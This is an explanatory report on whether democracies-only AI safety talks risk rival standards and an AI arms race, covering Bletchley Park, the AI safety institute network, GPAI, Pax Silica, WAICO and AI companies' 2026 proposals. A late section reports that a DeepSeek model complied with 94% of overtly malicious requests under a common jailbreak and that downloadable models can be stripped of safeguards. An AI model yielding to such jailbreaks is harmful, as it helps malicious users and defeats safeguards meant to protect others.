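# Democracies-only AI safety talks: the risk of rival standards and an AI arms race

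## What is the worry about democracies-only AI safety talks?

Democracies-only AI safety talks are meetings where allied or democratic states, without China and other states, try to agree on how to test, limit and report the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Few of these forums have a strict rule about political systems. Most choose their members by alliance or invitation, and usually describe them as "like-minded". People argue about China's absence because only the United States is ahead of China in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

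Critics of democracies-only AI safety talks expect the Chinese government to respond with rules of its own. They think the two sets of rules will be incompatible, and that the two sides will race to build powerful AI with less care than either would like. Supporters think democracies will agree sooner, and on better rules, if they start among themselves.

Several proposals for a coalition of democracies appeared in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that the Chinese government is willing to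 deal with AI risks but wants an equal seat when governments write the standards.

### Four kinds of safety standard

An AI safety standard is an agreed way to define, test, limit or report dangers from AI systems. Standards bodies, governments and professions can all write one.

Technical standards are specifications for how to build, document or manage a system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets requirements and leaves the detail to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. A system that meets their standards is presumed to comply with the Act in all 27 member states, as Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. China has its own national AI standards, which are mandatory.

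Evaluation methods are ways of running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Differences in method have already led friendly governments to different results. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore (government-backed bodies that test advanced models) gave the same model the same school maths problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The three teams swapped code and output logs, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's answers and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's figure then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. On a reading test, the American team put more work into its instructions to the model and recorded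 a score almost ten points higher than the British team's.

Other test settings can also affect results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later joint test in which one of two models did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed.

Danger thresholds are agreed points at which a developer has to slow down, stop or add safeguards. For example, a company might promise to pause development if a model gets a certain result on a certain test. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow who used to chair the risk group of the international anti-money-laundering body, proposes an earlier trigger. Governments would agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps of development to slow or pause when those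 signs appear. Any such threshold depends on evaluation methods. An agreement to pause at 50% does little if one country's testers get 45% and another's get 55% from the same model.

Professional norms govern what researchers publish and whom they tell when something goes wrong. In computer security, for example, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Under a similar norm in AI, a laboratory that discovered a way around models' safeguards would warn other laboratories before publishing the method.

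### When differences do harm

Countries can regulate AI differently without making anyone worse off. Britain, for example, leaves AI to its existing regulators, while the EU wrote one broad law. Coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere", as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, but it does require attention to the gaps that arise when companies develop and sell AI across borders.

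Different standards become harmful when obeying one country's rule means breaking another's, or when testers in one country can't use results from the other. The planned move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break is one example. In workshops for *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025), a study of that move, one researcher worried that some countries would forbid "hybrid" encryption, which combines old and new methods, while others would insist on it. No single product could satisfy both. Countries could avoid such conflicts by writing standards lenient enough to accept each other's, but this is hard because standards bodies exist to narrow the acceptable choices, and a country that accepts a foreign standard has to trust the people who wrote it.

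People in the field call the bad outcome fragmentation, in which rules and forums split into separate systems that do not recognise one another's results. Its most severe form is rival standards, which are incompatible and each backed by a major power and its partners.

Even if rival standards are incompatible, they are not necessarily dangerous. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the world's mobile networks ran on two incompatible standards, GSM and CDMA. Faveri and colleagues say that big firms such as Nokia and Qualcomm thrived, while smaller handset makers that could not afford to support both lost out. This hurt competition and consumers but did not make phones less safe, so critics of exclusion need to show more than incompatibility.

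### The argument in three links

The worry about democracies-only talks is really a chain of three claims:

1. Leaving states out of the talks produces separate standards.
2. Separate standards weaken coordination on the dangers of AI.
3. Weak coordination makes an AI arms race faster or less safe.

In an AI arms race, states speed up military or general AI development because they fear a rival will get ahead. The worry holds only if three claims are all true. If each has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is about 34%.

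Exclusion leads to separate standards only if the excluded state can write its own and would have joined in common standards had the others let it in. China can plainly write its own, but it is much less obvious that it would have joined in common ones. States often diverge for domestic reasons. The EU, Britain and the United States belong to most of the same international groups, yet the EU requires outside assessors for high-risk systems, while the other two prefer companies to audit themselves.

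Exclusion also has to be fairly thorough. A government that is missing from one forum may be busy in another, as China is in the international standards bodies. Its scientists may also be meeting foreign colleagues in track 2 dialogue, which means talks between experts who do not represent their governments. (When some officials join in, people call it track 1.5.)

Rival standards would harm coordination only if they differed on something both sides need in common, such as a test result or a danger threshold, and no one could translate between the two systems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers a good counter-argument to the worry. It treats uniform global standards as unrealistic while states distrust each other, and holds that partial coordination still has value because willing parties at least learn how the others will respond. Lasting arrangements often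 begin small and expand. If that is right, a democracies-only agreement should be compared with no agreement at all, and it might be the better option. Much then depends on whether outsiders will later accept rules they had no part in writing.

Weak coordination is thought to worsen the race because each side fears that the other won't hold back. Political scientists call this a security dilemma: states cannot tell whether one another's precautions are defensive, so the precautions leave everyone less safe. In AI, a government that might be glad to slow down carries on because it suspects that its rival is carrying on. Wagman states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

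That confidence needs verification, meaning ways to check that another party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that parties are better off keeping the agreement. Shared standards could help, since inspectors need to know what they are measuring, but without verification they would do little to reassure anyone. This claim also assumes that governments set their pace partly by what they believe about each other. If profit and military ambition would drive them just as hard anyway, standards would make little difference to the race.

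An arms race may also cause exclusion and split standards, as well as result from them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race weakens regulation at home and cooperation abroad, because everyone professes support for responsible AI but puts off binding rules. In September 2026, for example, Donald Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules. He answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and should stay ahead, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the race comes first, exclusion and split standards are partly results of it, and including China in the talks would solve only part of the problem.

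Chinese complaints support this worry. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led jointly by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, blames a "zero-sum game mindset" for making countries less able and less willing to take part in global AI safety work. That passage refers to export controls and technological blockades, which an invitation to a meeting would not lift.

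### The dispute over Bletchley Park

These arguments took shape in 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the first global summit on AI safety and had to decide whether to invite China. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on what the summit should aim to achieve. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim report that several participants saw the summit as perhaps the only chance to include China. Other important venues, such as the OECD, the G7 and meetings called by the United States, "will likely exclude China by default", and the United Nations might be too slow.

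The best reason to think that exclusion splits standards also came from the workshop. China is more likely to adopt a framework it believes it helped create, and its AI policy was still "plastic" in 2023 but would harden as the government issued its own rules. On this view, a later invitation is worth much less than an early one. One attendee opposed inviting China, and Garfinkel and Heim list real drawbacks: other participants might lose enthusiasm, there would be more discord, and people would speak less freely about some topics with Chinese officials in the room.

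Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to reduce risks from AI, went further in August. He said that holding the summit without China could make things worse, because China might feel that Britain and the West "are trying to weaponise AI against it", as O'Callaghan reported in *Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*. This is a version of the security dilemma, in which excluding China could feed the arms race simply by looking hostile, whether or not it led to rival standards. Tegmark offered this as a warning and gave no past case to support it.

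In September, the British government invited China to its global AI summit. The government said it could not keep the public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, and it repeated this reason in an October answer to UK Parliament.

Many people thought including China in AI safety talks was a mistake. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a technology investment firm, argued that Chinese AI regulation serves political control more than safety, that China has a record of using international bodies for its own ends, and that democracies had not yet agreed among themselves on what to govern. Its evidence came largely from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms. It said delegates from Chinese companies there had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove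 they had voted as instructed, and some had orders to obstruct study groups until the others accepted Chinese proposals. This is a serious charge against inclusive forums, but Air Street also conceded that many of these efforts had failed so far because democracies joined together to block them. The democracies did so within a body that included China.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask for China's invitation to be withdrawn. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, she wrote, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes a passage in which Truss also pointed to Britain's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks. Doubts about compliance matter most for a binding deal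 that nobody can verify, and less for a first meeting whose main aim was a joint statement about risks.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. American and EU officials had reportedly preferred to keep China out of the UK's AI summit, though a White House spokesperson later said the United States was fine with China attending, according to Politico's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*.

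China did not get a full seat at the Bletchley Park talks. Its officials attended on both days in November and signed the joint declaration, but the hosts did not invite them to a public meeting on safety and security risks, as Horsfall notes in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*. The rumour of a partial ban had already drawn criticism in October, when a Chinese security expert told Global Times that the "like-minded" countries were forming a "small circle" to shut China out.

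Since China did attend, we don't know what a complete snub would have done. In October, after China had received the British invitation, President Xi Jinping launched the country's own Global AI Governance Initiative. This counts somewhat against the critics of exclusion, because a separate framework appeared without a snub from the summit. But Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that Xi spoke one day after the United States had tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China.

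## Which countries are left out of which AI bodies?

The Bletchley summit put American and Chinese officials in one building, but much of the detailed work on AI standards since then has gone on in smaller groups. China is missing from four important ones: the network of AI safety institutes, the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD's AI partnership and a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. In July 2026 it launched a body of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has no members from North America, the EU or their main Asian allies. (The UN's talks on AI are open to all 193 member states.)

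| Body | Members | How a state gets in | Work on AI safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute network | Ten founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Invitation | Joint tests of models and shared testing methods |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States, plus the EU | Closed group | Voluntary code of conduct and company reports |
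| OECD partnership (GPAI) | 46 countries and the EU | Three conditions, an annual fee and the consent of all members | Broad principles and expert research |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Signing a US-led declaration | None; it deals with supply chains |
| WAICO | 38 founding states | Open to any state, with its Council's approval | Planned, but none so far |

### The AI safety institutes

Membership of the institute network matters most for safety standards, because its members work on how to test frontier models. Some also get access to models before their public release. The American institute, for example, has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

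The network grew out of the Bletchley summit (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, 2025), and the United States hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Its joint tests, such as a maths test on which American, British and Singaporean scores initially differed, are not binding. But they let testers find out why their results differ, a chance that countries outside the network miss.

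A country's political system is a poor predictor of whether it was a founding member. Singapore, which the same party has governed since 1959, was a founder, while India, Brazil and most of the world's other democracies were not. Founders didn't need to have an institute either, since Kenya had not yet set one up when it joined.

Alliances with the United States fit the list much better. The United States has defence treaties with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. It named Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" five months before the San Francisco meeting, and its navy has long used bases in Singapore. Kerry and colleagues think deep cooperation on AI tends to happen among "like-minded" economic and security partners, because wider groups have less common ground to work with.

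### The G7 and the OECD

The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7. That October, the G7 published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich market economies, added a reporting framework in which companies answer a questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the framework does not specify which tests they should run or when they should stop.

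*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update to the framework in May 2026 added more sources of data. A month later the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and their statements did not mention the Hiroshima process. The process may have less political backing than its technical work suggests.

The G7 countries are all democracies, but the group includes very few of the world's democracies. Countries cannot apply to join, though the hosts invite guests, who at Évian included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. A wider "Friends Group", which started with 49 countries and regions in 2024, supports the Hiroshima process but does not write its rules.

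The OECD's partnership is much larger. Fifteen members founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. It is based on the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which cover matters including transparency, robustness and accountability. The OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the phrase. They are a standard only in a loose sense, because two governments could both follow them and still test the same model in incompatible ways.

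OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists three conditions for joining GPAI. A country must formally adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. It also pays €20,000 a year. Existing members decide by consensus, so one member that keeps objecting can block an applicant.

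Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is a member despite the human-rights condition, which looks like a test of political systems. Either the members read the condition generously or they care more about something else. China would still have trouble getting in, because the United States, Japan and India are members and any of them could object.

China is not a member of GPAI, but it belongs to the G20, which endorsed the OECD's AI recommendations in June 2019, according to ITU. So the Chinese government has already accepted much of the language in the OECD's principles and is closer to them than its absence from GPAI suggests.

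China is also outside the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI. GPPi's *Global AI regulation at a time of transformation* (2026) says that the absence of China and the narrow range of like-minded states raise doubts about the treaty's legitimacy. It also expects exemptions for private companies and national security to weaken the treaty, and these would remain a problem even if China joined.

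### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, AI equipment and rare earths, which are metals that many electronic parts need. Members sign a non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report that ten more members joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026: five from Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), four from Europe (Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU itself) and Kazakhstan. This brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

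The signatories include countries that are not democracies. Kazakhstan is an authoritarian state, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which signed in January 2026, are ruled by monarchs. The list seems to reflect what the AI industry needs more than how its members are governed. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Chile and Argentina mine lithium, Kazakhstan has uranium and other important minerals, and Panama has the canal. The Gulf states can offer money and energy for data centres.

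Pax Silica does not write AI safety standards. The closest thing to a standard in its plans is a system that records where chips and minerals come from, so that trusted shipments can clear customs faster. The State Department wants to test the system in Panama's ports and extend it to other members if it works. The department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, a small sum for an industry that spends hundreds of billions.

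In July the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a regular dialogue between policy experts, discussed the group. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants wondered what the group had to offer, because it had no public framework or roadmap. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, even though they belonged to an American-led group.

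Critics of democracies-only safety talks should be careful about using Pax Silica as an example, because it does not write safety standards and so cannot create rival ones. It does show that the United States is organising its partners without China, and it may well add to Chinese suspicions.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. For a year no country publicly said it would join, as Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, points out. Then on 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai:

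- **Africa (10):** Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia
- **Asia (12):** Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan
- **Europe (3):** Belarus, Russia, Serbia
- **Latin America (4):** Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela

Eight more countries signed within about two weeks: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* gives the full list and describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

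WAICO's four broad aims under the agreement are to make AI available to everyone, expand international cooperation, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and deal with AI's risks together. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, analyzes the agreement article by article. Article 3 lists the alignment of "governance rules and technical standards" among WAICO's functions, so its members could in principle produce a rival to Western standards. The same article limits WAICO to civilian AI, which excludes the military systems that people often have in mind when they talk about an arms race.

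WAICO's Council is supposed to decide by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, as long as two-thirds of the members attend. If all 38 states ratified, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. China would have no formal veto under these rules, though it is the host and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member.

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force and does not yet have them. Magliveras thinks this low threshold is risky because, with three members, two could hold a valid meeting, and an organisation meant for the whole world would amount to a bilateral arrangement. China was the first to ratify, in early November 2026, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua. On 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman still spoke of WAICO as being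 set up, so the agreement was not yet in force and WAICO had no working Council that could adopt a standard.

Standards may also have become a lower priority. In 2025 a Chinese official, Ma Zhaoxu, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In November 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesman talked about practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

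### Is WAICO mostly for show?

Speakers at the July dialogue called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, Tanner and colleagues write. They also complained that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They were wrong about Africa, since African states make up a third of the founders. Their criticism of WAICO's commitments is stronger. At the launch, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Those are real offers, but they come from China's government rather than from WAICO, and neither involves testing dangerous models.

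Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She also suggests, in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), that its influence may come from Chinese AI models rather than from documents. Chinese models are cheap, and anyone can download and adapt many of them. Countries that build on these models might gradually adopt Chinese ideas of safety and governance. If so, WAICO may be important even without a published standard.

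Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. Caster still takes it seriously, because an organisation that trains officials and brings governments together can slowly change what they regard as normal practice. There is no evidence yet that WAICO has done this, but it is less than five months old.

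### Countries in both camps

At least five countries belong to both WAICO and one of the bodies that China is not in. Kenya helped found the institute network. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in GPAI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, when its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

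Kenya was the only African founder of the institute network, and Senegal is the only African member of GPAI. Both signed up to WAICO on its first day. Neither government seems to have felt it had to choose between the two sides, and both had good reason not to, since one side has the best models and the other offers training and cheap models.

Brazil, South Africa, Senegal and Indonesia, which all hold competitive elections, belong to WAICO, so it is not made up only of autocracies either. The membership lists do not fit well with the picture of AI governance as a contest between two blocs, though some participants in the July dialogue worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage people to see it that way. However, none of the five countries in both groups builds frontier models, so they can pass messages and documents between the two sides but cannot bring in a leading developer.

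Many countries are in neither camp. Nigeria, Egypt and Bangladesh, which together have well over 500 million people, are not among the institute network's founders, GPAI's members or WAICO's first 37 signatories. Discussions of exclusion are nearly always about China, which at least has the means to write its own standards.

### Was China turned away?

China is not known to have applied to any of these bodies and been refused. How it ended up outside them varies from body to body.

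China has never been a member of the G7, which does not accept applications. The United States did not include China when it brought together the network of AI safety institutes. China had no national institute at the time but has since set one up. Pax Silica exists largely to make its members less dependent on Chinese suppliers, so inviting China would defeat that purpose.

GPAI is the hardest to classify because China could adhere to the OECD's recommendation and apply, but does not appear to have tried. The Chinese government may not want to join an organisation whose rules other countries wrote, or it may expect a veto and want to avoid the embarrassment. An invitation might change its mind in the second case, but probably not in the first.

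Western governments are outside WAICO by choice. Article 10 opens membership to all states without political conditions, although the Council must approve each application. Magliveras expects that some, including the EU, will never be interested in joining because they already have their own binding rules, and doubts that WAICO's promoters mind very much, since they are mainly trying to attract countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

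## Why do some want democracies to set the standards first?

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put forward plans for international AI safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that all three want the United States to set the terms, but their plans for China are quite different.

### What the AI companies propose

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues for keeping China well behind in AI. The company thinks American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It wants the United States and its allies to extend that lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on advanced chips. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts "when possible", and expects them to go best while the United States is far ahead. It does not propose a new international body.

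In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would coordinate their safety tests, share chips and chipmaking equipment while denying them to adversaries, and defend one another against attacks that use AI. The coalition would later admit other countries that met its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join", Amodei writes, but if that proves impossible, the coalition should "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

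Amodei's plan ties safety standards to other commitments, including a defence pact aimed largely at China and a condition that coalition members reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese government might accept a common test for whether a model can help to make a biological weapon, but it is much less likely to accept either of those commitments. An agreement on testing alone would require less of its members.

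Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a looser proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. He wants a US-led forum that sets standards, analyses risks and makes AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). China could join on those terms, and it is already a member of one of Altman's models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

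It's hard to tell how much OpenAI wants democracies to set the standards first. In 2024, Altman called for a US-led coalition to stop authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, talked about a worldwide body in which China could "potentially participate" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). A month later, he described a forum for "the different democratic countries".

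In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposes an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. At first, companies would volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The plan never mentions China, but this requirement could apply to models "no matter their country of origin", so a Chinese company could submit a model for testing without its government joining any agreement. Hassabis hopes that other countries will then agree on shared standards.

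Hassabis told Axios that the body should be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House seems interested. Three days after the plan came out, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations.

All three companies would benefit from a single set of rules across rich countries, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

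### The lunch at Évian

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis made their case in person on 17 June, at a working lunch hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron during the G7 summit in Évian, France. Donald Trump and the other G7 leaders attended, along with representatives of several guest countries and the heads of about a dozen AI companies.

Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Altman asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that worked closely with "the international democratic community". Afterwards, Macron said the G7 would create a platform for "a couple of democracies to define standards", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*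 (2026).

Despite the speeches about democracy, the guests included Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the authoritarian president of Egypt. Altman sat between him and Trump, according to Semafor.

The press could not attend, and the published accounts conflict in places:

- **Whose idea was it?** Semafor credits Altman with the idea of an international forum, possibly led by the United States. CNBC's sources credited Amodei and Hassabis with proposing a US-led coalition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. These may simply be two proposals that reporters ran together.
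- **Did anyone bring up the American ban on foreigners using Anthropic's newest models?** The United States had imposed it five days earlier. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told POLITICO that the lunch did not address it "head-on". But the Financial Times reported that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, expressed concern about it, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*.
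- **Did Amodei propose a chip trade that excludes China?** The claim rests on one anonymous source, but it matches Amodei's essay closely enough to be believable.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, but the G7 leaders did agree at the summit to work towards "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up a safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). When the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier AI on 20 October, a high-level group of experts was still only an option (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

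China acted before the G7 had decided. On the day of the lunch, its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI organisation open to all countries, according to Quartz. A month later, 29 states founded WAICO.

### Small groups and strict rules

Supporters of a democracies-first approach can draw on an argument from political science. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom used a mathematical model to compare two ways of building an international organisation. One is to admit every state at the start, and the other is to begin with the states that most want to cooperate and admit the rest later. They found that the second way often leads to deeper cooperation, meaning rules that make states change their behaviour more.

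Suppose three governments are negotiating how long companies must test a frontier model before releasing it. The first wants 60 days, the second 30 and the third 5. If all three must agree on one number, and each would rather leave the talks than accept a longer period than it wants, they will end up with 5 days. Without the third government, the other two can agree on 30. If the third joins later, when it is more willing to accept longer testing, the 30-day rule may survive.

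Michael Gilligan challenged this supposed trade-off in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Gilligan showed that the trade-off arises because the models require every member to adopt the same policy. If the three governments could each promise a different number of days, they could sign up for 60, 30 and 5. The others would then not have to lower their promises to include the reluctant government, and its 5 days would be better than none.

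Which of them is right about AI depends on the standard. Gilligan's point applies well to testing periods, since countries can test for different lengths of time and still benefit from each other's tests. It applies less well to a threshold at which companies must pause. If one country sets a much higher threshold than the others, its companies can keep going while everyone else stops, and the stricter countries may abandon theirs. Testers need matching evaluation methods to compare results, but differences between political systems don't seem to be the main obstacle, since even the American and British institutes' methods differed at first.

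Democracy is also a flawed test for choosing the first members. The model of Downs and colleagues starts with the states that most want strict rules, and these need not be democracies. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain. The EU, by contrast, legally requires companies to evaluate their most capable models. If willingness to accept binding rules were the test, the United States might not be among the first members.

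A US-led group could still be worth having, because most of the leading companies are American and other governments can do little about frontier models without those companies. But this argument rests on American power, and it would apply equally if the United States were not a democracy.

### What talks might give away

Some people worry that safety talks would help China build more powerful AI. For example, experts may have to discuss which methods of attack work before they can agree on a test for whether a model can break into computer systems. A rival could use what it learned to improve its own models. Allies can share such details more freely.

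This is a good reason to choose the agenda carefully, but a weak reason to hold no talks, because governments can agree on when companies should report an accident without revealing how anyone trains a model.

China also has better ways to get American technology than a meeting about testing methods, which seems likely to leak little by comparison. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. It also cites a case in which US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China.

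### Would China keep its word?

Anthropic points to the record of Chinese AI companies. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the American AI safety institute tested a DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In April 2026, an independent assessment of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, found that it also refused dangerous requests far less often than American frontier models.

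These results are worrying, especially because Chinese labs often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. But no agreement required Chinese companies to do better, so the results don't show that China breaks agreements. They are also a fairly strong reason to include China, because an agreement between the US, the UK and Japan would not make DeepSeek's models refuse more requests.

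Ryan (2026) takes up this point in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei published by the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan argues that verification needs "visibility where the risks actually sit", and a coalition of friends can see only what its own members are doing. A biological weapon designed with AI would also threaten people whether or not their governments had joined. Ryan prefers the model of nuclear arms control, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were meant for rivals as well as friends.

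Verification could still fail even if every country took part. Ryan concedes that talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work. But the United States rejected the draft, so the collapse doesn't help the case for a democracies-only forum. Sceptics of inclusive talks have a better example in the Soviet Union, which joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Leaving the Soviet Union out would not have stopped the programme, but other countries might have been less complacent.

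AI may be even harder to inspect. Companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can see little of, as SiliconANGLE notes. Ryan proposes to start designing verification now, through a UN General Assembly process. That seems sensible, but Ryan does not explain how inspectors would detect cheating by a lab. Until somebody does, the case against inclusion is reasonable for binding limits, but much weaker for shared tests or warnings of accidents.

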